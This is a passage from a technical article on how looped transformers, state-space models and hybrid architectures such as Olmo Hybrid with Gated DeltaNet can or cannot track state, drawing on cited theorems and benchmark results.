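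Mozer and colleagues accept that chain of thought makes results from deep layers available to the lower layers, but they consider it wasteful for inferences that people make without noticing, such as settling which kind of bank a story means. They compare it to reading a book and having to keep reminding yourself how two characters are related. Their objection is to the extra computation and context, so it is compatible with the finding that written states extend what a shallow network can compute.

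### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it produces an output, which adds depth without adding weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's log-depth theorem covers such networks. For any regular language, they construct a block of eight layers that a network repeats ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and follows with nine more, for a total of

8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers

This comes to 89 layers for 1,024 tokens and 169 for about a million, with the same weights at every length. The version without looping needs only about four layers per round because each layer can have its round number built in, whereas repeated layers have to compute in every round which positions are still active.

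Mozer and colleagues object that looping doesn't let a network track a state indefinitely, because the state still moves up through the layers with each token and looping only adds depth.

The objection and the theorem are compatible. Any fixed number of loops limits the length of text over which a network can track the state. That limit grows in proportion to the number of loops if the network follows the state one token at a time, but doubles with every loop if it combines updates in pairs. When the source has few states, the limit can be far longer than any ordinary text. When the source has very many states and no special structure, the lists needed for pairwise combination no longer fit in the residual stream, and the objection applies in full.

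Looping might also help when a step finishes too late, as in the questions about John Lennon's spouse, because the layers that needed its result run again once it is available. Mozer and colleagues report that repeating layers can work in an existing model after fine-tuning alone, and sometimes with no further training. They take this as a sign that the residual connections keep the formats of different layers aligned.

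A recent attempt to use looping for state prediction is hard to interpret. *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with about a billion parameters that predicts how a simulated environment responds to actions. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, the network predicted the exact outcome of five consecutive actions 68.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. On AlfWorld, which simulates household tasks, the network scored 51.6% and Claude scored 53.0%.

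The design also lets the network carry its final vector from one action to the next, so looping isn't the only possible cause of the good result. Lu and colleagues compared the network with general-purpose language models but not with an unlooped version of itself. Five actions are too few to test depth, since an ordinary transformer has enough layers for five updates. The network's accuracy was 67.2% after one action and 68.4% after five, so additional updates hardly made the task more difficult for it.

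### Why some recurrent networks share the limit

Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to their memory at every step, which forces training to proceed one token at a time. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba use a linear update instead:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here hᵢ is the memory after token i, xᵢ is the input, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. Because the update is linear, the memory is a sum with one term for each token so far. Each term is that token's contribution multiplied by the later A matrices. A computer can calculate this sum for all positions in parallel.

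*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba stay within TC⁰, as transformers do. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every step, so the sum requires only powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so the calculation only multiplies ordinary numbers. Circuits of fixed depth can do both. To follow a swap in the cup game, a layer has to move the contents of one memory entry into another, and which entries it moves has to depend on the token. An S4 layer can't do this because it applies the same matrix whatever the token is, and a Mamba layer can't because a diagonal matrix doesn't move anything between entries.

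The difference between the constrained and the exact belief update has the same form. The constrained update is a linear recurrence with a fixed matrix:

r_d − π = (r_{d−1} − π)T + (p(z_d) − π)

A recurrent layer with a fixed matrix could therefore compute it exactly, even for sources where a single attention head can't. Apart from rescaling, the exact update multiplies the belief by a different matrix for each token, and these matrices are generally not diagonal. A linear network needs such matrices to carry the exact belief forward in a single layer.

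Merrill and colleagues modified S4 so that the whole matrix A depends on the token, and proved that one layer of this network can recognise any regular language. They then compared it with a transformer, S4, Mamba and a nonlinear recurrent network on three tasks, each with 60 possible answers: combining even permutations of five objects, combining elements of a solvable group in which order matters, and adding modulo 60. The modified S4 and the nonlinear network learned all three with one layer, whatever the sequence length. On the two tasks in which order matters, the transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, and the transformer needed at least as many as the other two.

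The depth account predicts this for the five objects but not for the solvable group, which circuits of fixed depth can handle. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures either can't express the available shortcut or can't easily learn it. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) supports the second explanation in a general way. Its experiments on combining permutations suggest that transformers, and to a lesser extent Mamba, learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so what it learns from short sequences can carry over to longer ones.

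### A factor of two in the update

Gated DeltaNet (GDN) is a linear recurrent layer whose matrix depends on the token and isn't diagonal, but which is still efficient to train in parallel. Leaving out a factor that makes old contents decay, its matrix is

I − cβkkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1, and β lies between 0 and 1. In the original design, c is 1. Suppose that k is (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1. The matrix then replaces two memory entries with their average, which erases the information about which cup holds the ball. With c = 2, the same vector produces a swap. The change allows the matrix to have an eigenvalue close to −1, and a swap needs such an eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue was also the obstacle for one-head transformers on Mess3.

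In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues tested this factor on tasks written as short programs. In the state-tracking task, the program swaps values among five variables, and the model must give the value of one of them. In the recall task, the model must give one entry from a long list of bits. State-based recall combines the two. The program swaps values among five variables that point to places in the list, and the model must give the bit at one of those places. The table gives results at the largest size reported, 128 swaps or bits.

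| | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Low | Near-perfect | Degraded |
| GDN alone, c = 2 | Near-perfect | 68% | Degraded |
| Hybrid of GDN and attention, c = 2 | Near-perfect | Perfect | Essentially perfect |
| The same hybrid, c = 1 | 36% | Perfect | 57% |
| Accuracy of a random guess | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Removing the factor damaged tracking but not recall, as the theory predicts. Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid can solve state-based recall at every length, but a GDN network can't, and a transformer can't either if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The hybrid can follow the pointers with GDN layers and then fetch the bit with attention, or fetch all five bits first and then swap them.

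Mixing attention with recurrence therefore isn't enough to make a network good at tracking state. Merrill and colleagues report that two families of hybrid language models, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use GDN layers without the factor of 2. The training programs in the experiment also contained checks that revealed the state along the way, which made tracking easier to learn, so the experiment doesn't show that a hybrid could learn a source like the rarely revealed cycles.

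### A hybrid language model

Merrill and colleagues also trained Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It largely follows the recipe of Olmo 3, a transformer of the same size, but uses GDN with c = 2 in three quarters of its layers. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and matched its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. Its final loss was only slightly lower, at about 2.14 compared with 2.17, but loss falls so slowly late in training that a small difference corresponds to a large saving in tokens.

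On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of this gap comes from adapting the hybrid to long texts with a different method, which removes its position encodings. With the method used for Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9. With either method, the hybrid did slightly worse than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens.

To compare the architectures under matched conditions, the researchers trained a series of smaller models and fitted the usual formula for loss,

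loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. The differences in E and A were inconclusive. The fits imply that a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, although the larger figure extrapolates well beyond the models in the study.

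Merrill and colleagues treat language modelling as many small tasks, and explain the advantage by arguing that a more expressive network can learn more of them. The advantage could also come from longer memory, because the attention layers that GDN replaced could read only the most recent 4,096 tokens, whereas a GDN layer can carry information from the whole text. Either could improve the loss overall, so we can't tell from that improvement alone which explanation is right.

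### Which predictions improve

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the losses of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on the same tokens. The hybrid's loss was lower by an average of 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs, which means it gave the correct token about 4% more probability. On function words, the difference was 0.024 nats. The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared where the text repeated a long earlier sequence, and it was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones in all seven kinds of text.

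The depth account predicts the result for repeated text, since attention can copy the next token without tracking anything. The broad gain on content words is harder to attribute to depth. Li and Merrill suggest that these words depend on an evolving state of the discourse, such as who is present and what has happened to them.

They also ran controlled tests with 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the word that depended on it. The hybrid was better at choosing the pronoun for a person introduced earlier and at recalling which of two entities had a given attribute. The transformer was better at producing the right closing bracket. But in the tests that favoured the hybrid, each fact appears once and doesn't change afterwards. A fixed number of layers can look up such a fact, so a limit on successive updates doesn't explain the hybrid's advantage. The 4,096-token window doesn't explain it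 either, because the clues were well within it. Perhaps it is easier for a model to learn to keep a fact in a running memory than to learn the right lookup.

Interventions on other hybrids show how the two kinds of layer can work together. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. At the last position, they then replaced the output of one block of recurrent layers with that block's output from a prompt that asked about a different word. In 99% of cases, the model answered the other prompt's question. Replacing the output of any other recurrent block in this way had no effect.

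The recurrent block determines the query that the next attention layer uses to find the correct pair. Deleting the block reduced that layer's attention to the correct pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered correctly because later attention layers recovered the answer. One of the two solutions to state-based recall divides the work in the same way. Because the word list never changes, Zeng and colleagues show how a hybrid forms a query but not how it tracks a state.

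### Recurrence and parallel training

Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by what the recurrence connects and by how many tokens the network takes in per recurrent step. The table gives an example of each combination they found.

| What the recurrence connects | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper layers to shallower ones | Looped transformer | Recirculation | None found |
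| Earlier positions to later ones | Block-recurrent transformer | Mamba, DeltaNet | DeltaProduct |
| Both | Recurrent memory transformer | Feedback transformer | COCONUT |

A looped transformer processes all the tokens before it repeats its layers, so the state still moves up through the layers. Recirculation returns the deep result at one token to a shallow layer before the network processes the next token, so the state can be carried forward indefinitely. COCONUT feeds an activation vector back as input several times before the next token. This works like chain of thought without words, and a vector can hold much more than the roughly 16 bits in a written token.

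Carrying the state forward slows training. If processing each token requires the top layer's result from the previous one, a text of 8,000 tokens takes 8,000 successive passes instead of one. Mozer and colleagues suggest passing the state forward only once per sentence or block, or starting with an ordinary transformer and adding recurrence late in training.

They argue that any network whose training is fully parallel across the text must have some limit on how it updates a state. That limit can be higher than a transformer's, as it is for DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. DeltaNet's updates are linear, so a computer can combine them in pairs and process n tokens in about log₂ n rounds. A single layer performs all of these rounds, whose number grows with the length of the text, while a transformer would have to spread them over many layers. Nonlinear updates generally can't be combined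 into a compact form, so a network that uses them can't be trained in parallel this way.

### Changing the objective

The training objective doesn't change what a given set of layers can compute, so if a transformer fails with next-token training but succeeds with another objective, its architecture didn't cause the failure. Mozer and colleagues describe several objectives that steer ordinary transformers towards states they can compute without a long chain. These include next-latent prediction, which Teoh and colleagues introduced in 2025, and the previous-token prediction of the Belief State Transformer. That model's success at finding paths also depended on its second encoder, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

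Transformers failed on the rarely revealed cycles in Hu and colleagues' cyclic sources. They learned the same kind of state changes when the training target was the true state at every step, and a recurrent network learned them without that target. The failure therefore came from combining a transformer with weak evidence about the state.

A better training objective can't remove a limit that comes from depth, such as the one that probably applies to permutations of five objects. The game with three cups would be a more promising test of a new objective, because it has a complete shortcut that the language models in Li, Guo and Andreas's experiments didn't learn.
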